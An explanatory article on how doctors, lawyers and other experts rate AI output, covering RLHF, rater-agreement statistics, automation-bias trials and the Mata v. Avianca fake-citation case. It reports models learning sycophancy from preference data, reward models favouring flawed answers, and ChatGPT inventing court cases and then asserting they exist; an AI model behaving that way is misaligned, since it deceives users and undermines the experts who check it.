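# Feedback from domain experts who are new to AI

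## How expert judgement is used to train and check AI

Doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals give feedback on what AI systems produce. Most of this feedback now concerns language models, which learn from very large collections of text to write text of their own, including answers to medical questions, draft contracts and code. Developers use the feedback to shape how a model answers and to measure how good its answers are. Hospitals and law firms rely on it to catch errors before anyone acts on an answer. These experts usually know their own field well, but many know far less about how language models behave, and models can go wrong in ways that a colleague or a student would not.

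### Three places where a judgement enters

In the simplest kind of judgement, an expert such as a lawyer reads a question and two answers, then clicks the better answer. Developers call the record of many such choices preference data. They use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score highly based on those choices.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered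 another 31,000 prompts, and training pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The reward model replaced the human raters in that step, so its scores reflected any mistakes it had learned from them.

Experts also grade a model's answers using a rubric, a written list of criteria, which they often write themselves. For *ProfBench* (2025), a test of models on professional work, 38 annotators with a doctorate, an MBA or equivalent experience wrote around 15 to 60 criteria for each of 80 tasks and gave each criterion a weight. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so even well-qualified people seldom get a rubric right in one draft. In medicine, 262 physicians helped to build HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Developers can give a finished rubric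 to another model, which applies it to thousands of answers, so a criterion that rewards the wrong thing does so every time.

The third use of expert judgement is approving AI output at work, as when a doctor signs a letter or a lawyer files a brief that a model has drafted. People often call this keeping a human "in the loop". Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes the phrase as unclear because it could mean making the big decisions, reviewing the AI's work, or taking over in an emergency. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect all three. A signature on file doesn't show how carefully the expert checked the output.

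The boundaries between the three are loose. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and recorded which they chose, so a professional who is only trying to get some work done can also produce preference data. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, covers this among several collection methods.

### How professionals came to do this work

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed an early method that non-experts could use to teach a system. Their contractors read a description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. Five years later, OpenAI's contractors had harder material, and the company first screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting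 harmful text, but not for profession.

Raters without professional knowledge can judge only the style of an answer about drug interactions or contract law, because they cannot tell a right dose from a wrong one or a sound legal argument from a faulty one. Developers now hire professionals on a large scale, many of them through intermediaries such as Mercor, a San Francisco start-up. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*, reported that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, who grade tasks such as a financial memo or a legal brief against detailed rubrics, and that it was paying out about $2 million a day. By August it was paying out more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported top advertised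 rates of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

### Two kinds of knowledge

These recruiters are hiring for domain expertise, which is professional knowledge of the subject an AI system is answering about. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI models behave and fail, and a person can have a great deal of either without having any of the other.

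Suppose a model answering a question about a child's medicine gives the wrong dose and cites a clinical trial that never took place. Four readers might handle the answer as follows.

| | High AI literacy | Low AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| **High domain expertise** | A pharmacist who has tested many models catches the dose, and looks up the trial as a matter of routine | A pharmacist new to AI catches the dose, but trusts the trial because the reference looks complete |
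| **Low domain expertise** | A software engineer looks up the trial and finds nothing, but has no idea that the dose is wrong | A parent finds the answer clear and kind, and misses both faults |

Selection procedures concentrate on the rows of this table. The experts behind *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, each had at least three years of practice, sat an examination in their domain and then completed a trial annotation that a senior colleague reviewed. *ProfBench* tested its recruits on domain expertise and on their understanding of the annotation task, including attention to detail and working under ambiguity. These checks are sensible, but the pharmacist in the top right-hand cell could pass them all, because someone can know how to carry out a rating task without knowing how the thing being rated tends to fail. The research literature records expertise in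 a similar way. In the coding scheme of *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026), a survey of how papers report on their annotators, the entry for expertise level covers specialised knowledge relevant to the task, with medical professionals and legal experts among its examples.

An expert who knows the field but not AI can misread a model's output in four ways. One is to mistake fluent writing for careful work. Clean structure and complete citations in a junior lawyer's memo are evidence of work because they take effort to produce. A language model can write a well-formed citation to a case that does not exist about as easily as to one that does, so polish in its output is much weaker evidence that the content was checked.

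A related problem is that experts can mistake a model's stated reason for the actual cause of its answer. If a doctor asks a model why it recommended a drug, the model will write a reason. The pharmacology may be excellent, but the reason is also generated text and may not describe what led to the recommendation. Questioning a model therefore tells the doctor less about how it will handle the next patient than questioning a trainee would.

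Another mistake is to treat a model's agreement as confirmation. A colleague's second opinion is useful because the colleague might have disagreed. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, which they can learn from preference data. The Verge's article *Feeding the machine* calls such data a crude signal, from which models readily learn tricks like "tell the user they've made an excellent point" instead of checking facts against reliable sources. Consulting a second model may help less than expected. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that pre-trained language models tended to agree with one another more than human raters did, and suggested that this could reflect bias and a lack of diversity among the models.

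The last mistake is to expect a model to fail where a person would. Examiners ask hard questions because a candidate who can manage a rare syndrome can almost certainly manage a common cold. That inference works for people because they mostly learn the easy material first. A model may handle the syndrome correctly but get the patient's age wrong, and an expert who checks only the difficult passages will miss the error.

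All four are rules of thumb that work well on people, not mistakes about medicine or law. Experienced professionals have had decades to come to rely on them.

### From choices to a score

To see what such mistakes do in training, it helps to know how a click becomes a number. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into scores:

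P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater, shown answers A and B to the same prompt, picks A. The reward model gives each answer a single number, its reward, written r_A for answer A and r_B for answer B. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The formula gives 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

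Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. Only gaps between rewards matter for this. Adding ten to every reward changes none of the predictions, which is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value. Turned round, the formula gives the gap from the choices:

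r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and P / (1 − P) is the odds that a rater picks A.

The reward model learns which answers raters chose, not whether those answers are true. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities that a single score has to reflect, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the screen. Two physicians might both click answer B, one because it corrects a dangerous dose and the other because it sounds more reassuring, and their records would be identical. If a reassuring tone is easier to learn than pharmacology, the reward model may well learn to favour that tone instead.

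### Measuring agreement

Developers seldom have an answer key for questions like these, so they commonly check raters against each other. Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different raters judge the same item. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among their raters and considered it quite high.

Raw percentages flatter, though, because people agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort items into categories:

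κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two lawyers each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they split on the remaining 10, with each lawyer accepting 90 in total. They agree on 90% of the answers, but two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. So κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which means the lawyers' agreement is less than half of the way from chance to perfect.

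Figures of that size are common. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 items from a public preference dataset, with two people labelling each item. Their weighted kappa, an agreement score that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was between 0.38 and 0.48, depending on the measure. If chance agreement among OpenAI's raters was about 50%, their 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.45, which is similar. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no evidence that people compare two answers more reliably than they score one, a common defence of preference data. Agreement was similar in the two formats, and when the same person judged the same pair in both, their stated preference matched their scores only 60% of the time.

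Where raters give numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. In its simplest form,

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and noise)

so if the quality of the answers accounts for a variance of 3 and everything else for 1, the ICC is 0.75. There are several versions. Some count it as disagreement when one rater is consistently harsher than another, and some ignore it; some describe a single rater, and others the average of a panel, which is always the more flattering number when raters agree at all. An ICC without its version is hard to interpret.

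Kappa and the ICC both describe whether raters agree. Neither can tell whether they are right.

### When raters share a mistake

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, five raters check a batch of answers that each contain one error. Each rater spots the error 70% of the time, and the developer goes with the majority.

If the raters' misses are independent, so that one person's lapse doesn't change the chance of another's, the majority does better than any single rater. A majority of the five spots the error when three, four or five raters do, with probabilities of 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, for a total of 83.7%. With eleven raters the figure would be 92%, and with twenty-five about 98%, which is the usual argument for buying more labels.

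Now suppose that all five raters miss the same 30% of items, perhaps because those answers cite convincing references and none of the five knows that models invent them. This is a shared error, a mistake that most raters make on the same items. The majority is right 70% of the time, and that would not change with five hundred raters.

A developer who chose between the panels using only kappa, an agreement statistic, would pick the worse one. Any two raters in the second panel give identical verdicts throughout, so their kappa is 1. In the first panel, any two raters agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of items, which is exactly the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. The result is this extreme because every answer in the batch contains an error.

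The same mistake can then pass into a reward model. If raters compare each answer whose flaws are commonly missed with a sound one, and 90% prefer the flawed answer, the reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the flawed answer. Collecting more choices from similar raters makes this estimate more precise but does not reduce the gap.

Allowing for human error may not help either, if the allowance is for the wrong kind of error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, which is reasonable for people watching two-second clips. In this example, the same assumption makes matters worse. Only the dissenting 10% of raters are right, but some of their answers now count as noise, so the best-fitting gap grows from 2.2 to ln 17, about 2.8.

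Real reward models do not fit each pair this neatly, since they generalise from one prompt to the next. *Diverging Preferences*, a study of why annotators disagree, found that standard reward models fail to distinguish a unanimous judgement from a bare majority, and tend to favour one answer heavily even where people are divided. If this is right, a minority of raters who notice a fault may have even less influence than the formula suggests. The study sorts the causes of disagreement into underspecified tasks, style, refusals and errors.

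In the final stage of training, the method of Ouyang and colleagues adjusts the language model to raise its reward, minus a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model used to give a flawed answer and a sound one equally often, and the flawed answer's reward is higher by ln 9. With a penalty weight of 1, the best balance between reward and penalty is for the model to give the flawed answer nine times as often as the sound one. If the weight is halved, the ratio rises to 81 to 1.

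A developer can test a reward model by checking whether it predicts the choices of people whose judgements it was not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters in the training set, which is good evidence that they had learned more than the quirks of particular individuals. However, a mistake common to all five groups would have made the unseen group easier to predict, so the result is no evidence against shared error.

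New information can expose an error that all the raters share. It might come from a colleague who has the knowledge they lack, a database where they can look up a citation, or an outcome that eventually proves somebody wrong. Shared errors are harder to find when the model knows more about the task than anyone available to check it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are at the task. Many of these methods try to give the judge better information, for instance by having one AI system criticise another's answer, but a person still gives the verdict.

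## Trained physicians given wrong diagnostic advice

A doctor who asks a language model for help with a diagnosis has to notice when the answer is wrong, using medical knowledge, a general sense of how models fail, or both. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had some of each.

### The trial in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, ran the trial with colleagues, and the journal NEJM AI later published it. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 licensed physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

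Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from short written accounts. They could use conventional reference sources and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group had access to the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them. For the other group, the researchers deliberately added clinically significant errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

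The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, awarded points for each part. A physician who followed a wrong recommendation could therefore lose points on several parts of the same case.

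| | Sound advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the plain gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

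These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the second group named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, a fall of nearly 29 points. So wrong advice misled many of the doctors, but not all. The second group's scores varied much more (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as one would expect if some physicians caught an error and others lost most of the marks for that case.

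Some of the apparent resistance may come from doctors who never looked at the advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The rest can't have been misled by it, so the loss was presumably larger among those who consulted it.

### What the comparison leaves out

Every physician in the trial had access to advice, so the 14-point gap is between doctors with sound advice and doctors with partly wrong advice. It doesn't show how either group would have done alone. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), the abstract of a talk, describes the drop as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial did not include such a group.

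Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors get 60% of cases right working alone, 88% with sound advice, and 36% with wrong advice. A group given wrong advice in half of its cases would then average 62%. A trial built like this one would report a fall of 26 points from the 88% achieved with sound advice, although the doctors did slightly better than they would have without AI. With other numbers, the same fall could leave them much worse off than if they had worked alone.

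An earlier trial by the same group had an arm without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which appeared in Nature Health according to LUMS, Qazi's university, covered 58 physicians who had also had training. Those with access to the model scored 71.4% on average, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The second figure is well below the 73.3% scored with half the advice wrong. This suggests that the flawed advice did not leave doctors worse off than no advice, but it is only a hint, because the two trials had different participants and may have used different cases.

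Neither trial had an untrained arm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial with planted errors shows that training did not prevent the harm, but does not measure the effect of training or show that training is useless. Without the course, the fall might have been 25 points, or the same 14. Qazi's talk attributes the earlier trial's adjusted gain of 27.5 points to a "structured AI literacy intervention", but both groups in that trial had taken the course and differed only in access to the model.

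The trials suggest that the knowledge these doctors lacked was probably at least partly medical, which a course of this kind can't supply. A doctor who has learned that models make mistakes has reason to be on guard in all six cases, but still needs medical knowledge to work out which three contain wrong advice. If the 42.6% in the earlier trial is any guide, many of these doctors could not have solved such cases unaided, and someone who can't solve a case is poorly placed to judge someone else's answer.

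*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. To signal which cases to distrust, the researchers showed half of the physicians the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was based on the average of three models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

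That is a useful gain, though the test probably favoured the traffic light. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the three other models had no particular reason to share them. In ordinary use, other models may make the same mistake as the first, and the light would then be green despite the error.

### The same advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, in a reply to the trial, objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who read a misprinted textbook or followed bad advice from a senior consultant might have lost the same 14 points. Calling the effect automation bias implies that the machine caused it, but nobody in the trial received the same errors presented as a human's advice.

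Another experiment did make that comparison. According to Sánchez, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a commentary on the work, the researchers concluded that physicians "were not able to effectively filter inaccurate advice". The objection therefore looks right on the narrow question of what to call the effect. The Pakistani trial shows that bad advice does harm, and the best available comparison gives no sign that it does more harm when it comes from a machine than from a person. This is what one would expect if doctors judge a model's advice by the rules they learned for judging advice from colleagues.

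The fact that doctors would also have missed a colleague's errors does not make a hospital safer if it relies on them to catch a model's. A model's errors can also spread more widely. One consultant's misconception reaches the people who ask that consultant, whereas a popular model may give the same wrong answer to every doctor who describes a similar patient. According to the commentary, nobody can regulate what physicians tell one another, but developers can change how a system presents its advice.

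Doctors can also err by rejecting correct advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the model alone outscored physicians who had access to it by 11.5 points, so they left some good advice unused. The trial does not establish whether they rejected it, failed to ask for it or lost marks in writing up their answers. Whatever the reason, teaching doctors simply to trust models less could cause more misdiagnoses than it prevents, particularly where the model is more accurate than they are.

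### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors in practice often find out what happened to the patient and can use this to correct their mistakes, which the vignettes didn't allow. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would use such outcomes to overrule a mistaken AI system, as the European Union's AI Act expects human overseers to do. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited through Prolific.

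The participants imagined treating a made-up disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug of unproven effect. Sixty patients appeared one at a time. A label, supposedly from an AI system, described each patient as either highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

The labels did not predict whether the drug would help a patient. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points for every type of patient. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

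| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| **Experiment 1:** effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2:** patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Experiment 2:** effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them after 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also judged that an ineffective drug had a substantial effect.

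A false label can seem correct in practice. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 11 of the others. At a recovery rate of 70%, about 16 treated patients would recover in the first group and 8 in the second. A physician who remembers successes will conclude that the label was right. To discover that it was wrong, the physician has to compare rates instead of counts and notice that untreated patients recovered just as often. But the average physician had left only six or seven patients in the "highly sensitive" group untreated. Consistent with this, physicians who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it as more effective.

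Enthusiasm for AI does not seem to explain the results. In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

The study's artificial design limits what it can show about expertise. Because the disease was invented, physicians could not use their knowledge of real ones, and they had no histories, test results or other illnesses to consider. Practice in comparing treated patients with untreated ones would have helped them, but that has more to do with research method than with bedside medicine or AI. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with strong research training might do better.

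There was also no group with human labels or with no labels. However, the same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without explicitly saying that the labels came from an AI, which also supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

### Reading the AI's answer first

Physicians do not always defer to wrong advice. Orson Xu of Columbia University led a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, of nearly 800 people who diagnosed skin conditions using an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Participants ranged from laypeople to primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing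 rationale for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did.

This is hard to reconcile with the Pakistani result. Xu's explanation is that experts can check a rationale against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. If so, domain expertise protects doctors only as far as their own knowledge of the case extends. The primary care physicians in Xu's study may well have known more about the skin conditions they saw than the Pakistani physicians knew about their vignettes, though nobody has compared the two directly.

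Even experienced physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before reaching their own judgement, and most of all when it came with an explanation. One plausible reason is that a doctor who reads the AI's answer first may never form a view that could conflict with it, while one who already has a diagnosis in mind will notice if the AI's differs. Yet Vinas and colleagues describe showing the advice first as the most common arrangement in practice. The physicians in Pakistan could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked, so that trial can't show how much of the 14 points came from consulting it too early.

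The order effect matters for expert feedback because physicians who grade a model's answer, or pick the better of two, normally read the model's work first. Unless the task requires them to write down their own answer beforehand, they are in the same position as Xu's physicians were when they deferred most.

Most of this evidence comes from invented patients or test cases, where a mistake harms nobody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found less cause for concern. It compared the notes that physicians wrote with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They took this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But similar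 notes do not show whether the physicians would have caught a serious error.

### Mammography in the laboratory

In breast screening, researchers have studied both how wrong AI advice affects radiologists in the laboratory and how AI support affects a working screening programme.

In the best-known laboratory study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a score supposedly from an AI system. The first ten scores were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

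Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested score was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less with experience, but it still dropped from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. Diagnostic Imaging noted that the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI. The Pakistani trial also lacked that comparison.

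A smaller July 2026 study of a commercial AI tool filled that gap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers examine 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The tool marked regions it scored as suspicious. On 14 cancers it did not mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images, so the readers seem to have searched them less closely.

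False alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, compared with 21% without it. A radiologist can check a marked spot and dismiss it, but nothing prompts a second look at an unmarked one, and the reader may take the absence of a mark as reassurance. Sánchez treats the study as an early signal because it was small and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

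### The Swedish screening trial

Results were much better in a working programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

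Sensitivity in this trial depends on interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. In the AI group, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and there were another 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, so sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. In the other group, the rates were 5.0 and 1.76.

The improvement came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. AI support added 1.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have come to light during the follow-up period. Finding a dangerous tumour that early is the purpose of screening, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast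 cancer.

In the trial, the software gave each scan a risk score before anyone read it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader and that the reading workload fell by 44%. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Sorting alone could only reduce the number of readers, so the extra detections must have come from what the software showed the radiologists, or from the time and attention it freed.

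A radiologist in this workflow can check a mark on an image by looking at the place it indicates, while a doctor checking a written diagnosis, as in the vignette trial, has to go through much of the reasoning needed to reach it independently. Sánchez suggests that this difference may be why AI has helped in screening but has been less reliable in open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea. The Swedish radiologists also met the software's errors at their natural rate, whereas the Pakistani trial planted an error in half its cases and the study by Dratsch and colleagues planted one in 30% of its test images.

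The laboratory and screening results are compatible. Suppose software misses one cancer in ten. If sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, as it did in Chen's study, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. A gain of 4 points on the other nine-tenths would add 3.6 points, more than offsetting the loss. The Swedish trial's average could therefore have improved even if radiologists overlooked some women's cancers because the software had not marked them.

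ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, avoided the order effect. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the software acted as an independent third reader. If its risk score passed a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this arrangement superior to conventional reading. Radiologists who haven't seen the software's result can't defer to it, so they and the software are more likely to miss different cancers.

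## Lawyers who filed invented citations

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned that a model could be wrong, but many of them probably lacked the medical knowledge to spot its errors. Lawyers who file invented citations, by contrast, could have checked them, because a US case citation gives the parties' names and usually a volume and page in a published series of decisions. These lawyers either did not realise that they needed to check or did not get round to it.

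### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca*, describes what Schwartz did next.

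Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but he practised only in state courts and did not know this area of federal law. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

He first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). It replied that this was the law but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings in federal cases" and more cases. He worded each request as if such decisions existed, and ChatGPT responded with summaries and excerpts. It had invented at least six of the decisions.

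Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. He also searched for the full text of one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it, though Castel could not tell whether he searched before or after filing the brief. Schwartz told the court he had thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to access: "I just never thought it could be made up." But the citation placed *Varghese* in the Federal Reporter, a standard series of federal appeals decisions where a real case should have been easy to find, and the reference it gave belongs to a different case.

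Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and in April the court ordered copies. The pair submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death and became another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and found that LoDuca would have noticed the problem if he had read just the opening passages.

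Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. In May he told the court that this answer had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after Judge Castel raised the possibility of sanctions, and that the exchange had confirmed his suspicions. Castel counted the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

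Schwartz's basic mistake was to treat ChatGPT as a search engine that could verify its own results. When a search engine returns a case, a document about that case exists somewhere. ChatGPT had instead generated text in the style of a judgment, with what Schwartz called "indicia of reliability", such as case captions, judges from the right courts and detailed facts. It generated its assurance that *Varghese* existed in the same way, so the assurance was not evidence that the case was real.

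Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's challenge. He also rejected Schwartz's claim that until May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, understood that the court could not find the cases either, and failed to find two of them himself. Ignorance of AI is therefore a poor explanation for the excerpts filed on 25 April, though it may explain the brief of 1 March.

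### A count that is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, has collected such cases since April 2025. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI had made up. He leaves out mere allegations but includes some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

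The database held 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and about 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). The latest count, reported on 23 November 2026, is 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, not lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

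The pace seems to have slowed. Charlotin logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the first half or so of the fourth. Some of this fall may disappear as he finds more cases, since he seems to have added roughly a quarter of the pre-2026 cases after 2025 ended. The database held about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, but subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves about 940 from earlier years.

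Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The count doesn't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants draft with AI, how many of those contain an invented citation when they reach the court, or how many of the errors a judge notices and writes about. For example, the count would stay the same if twice as many people used models that were half as likely to invent cases.

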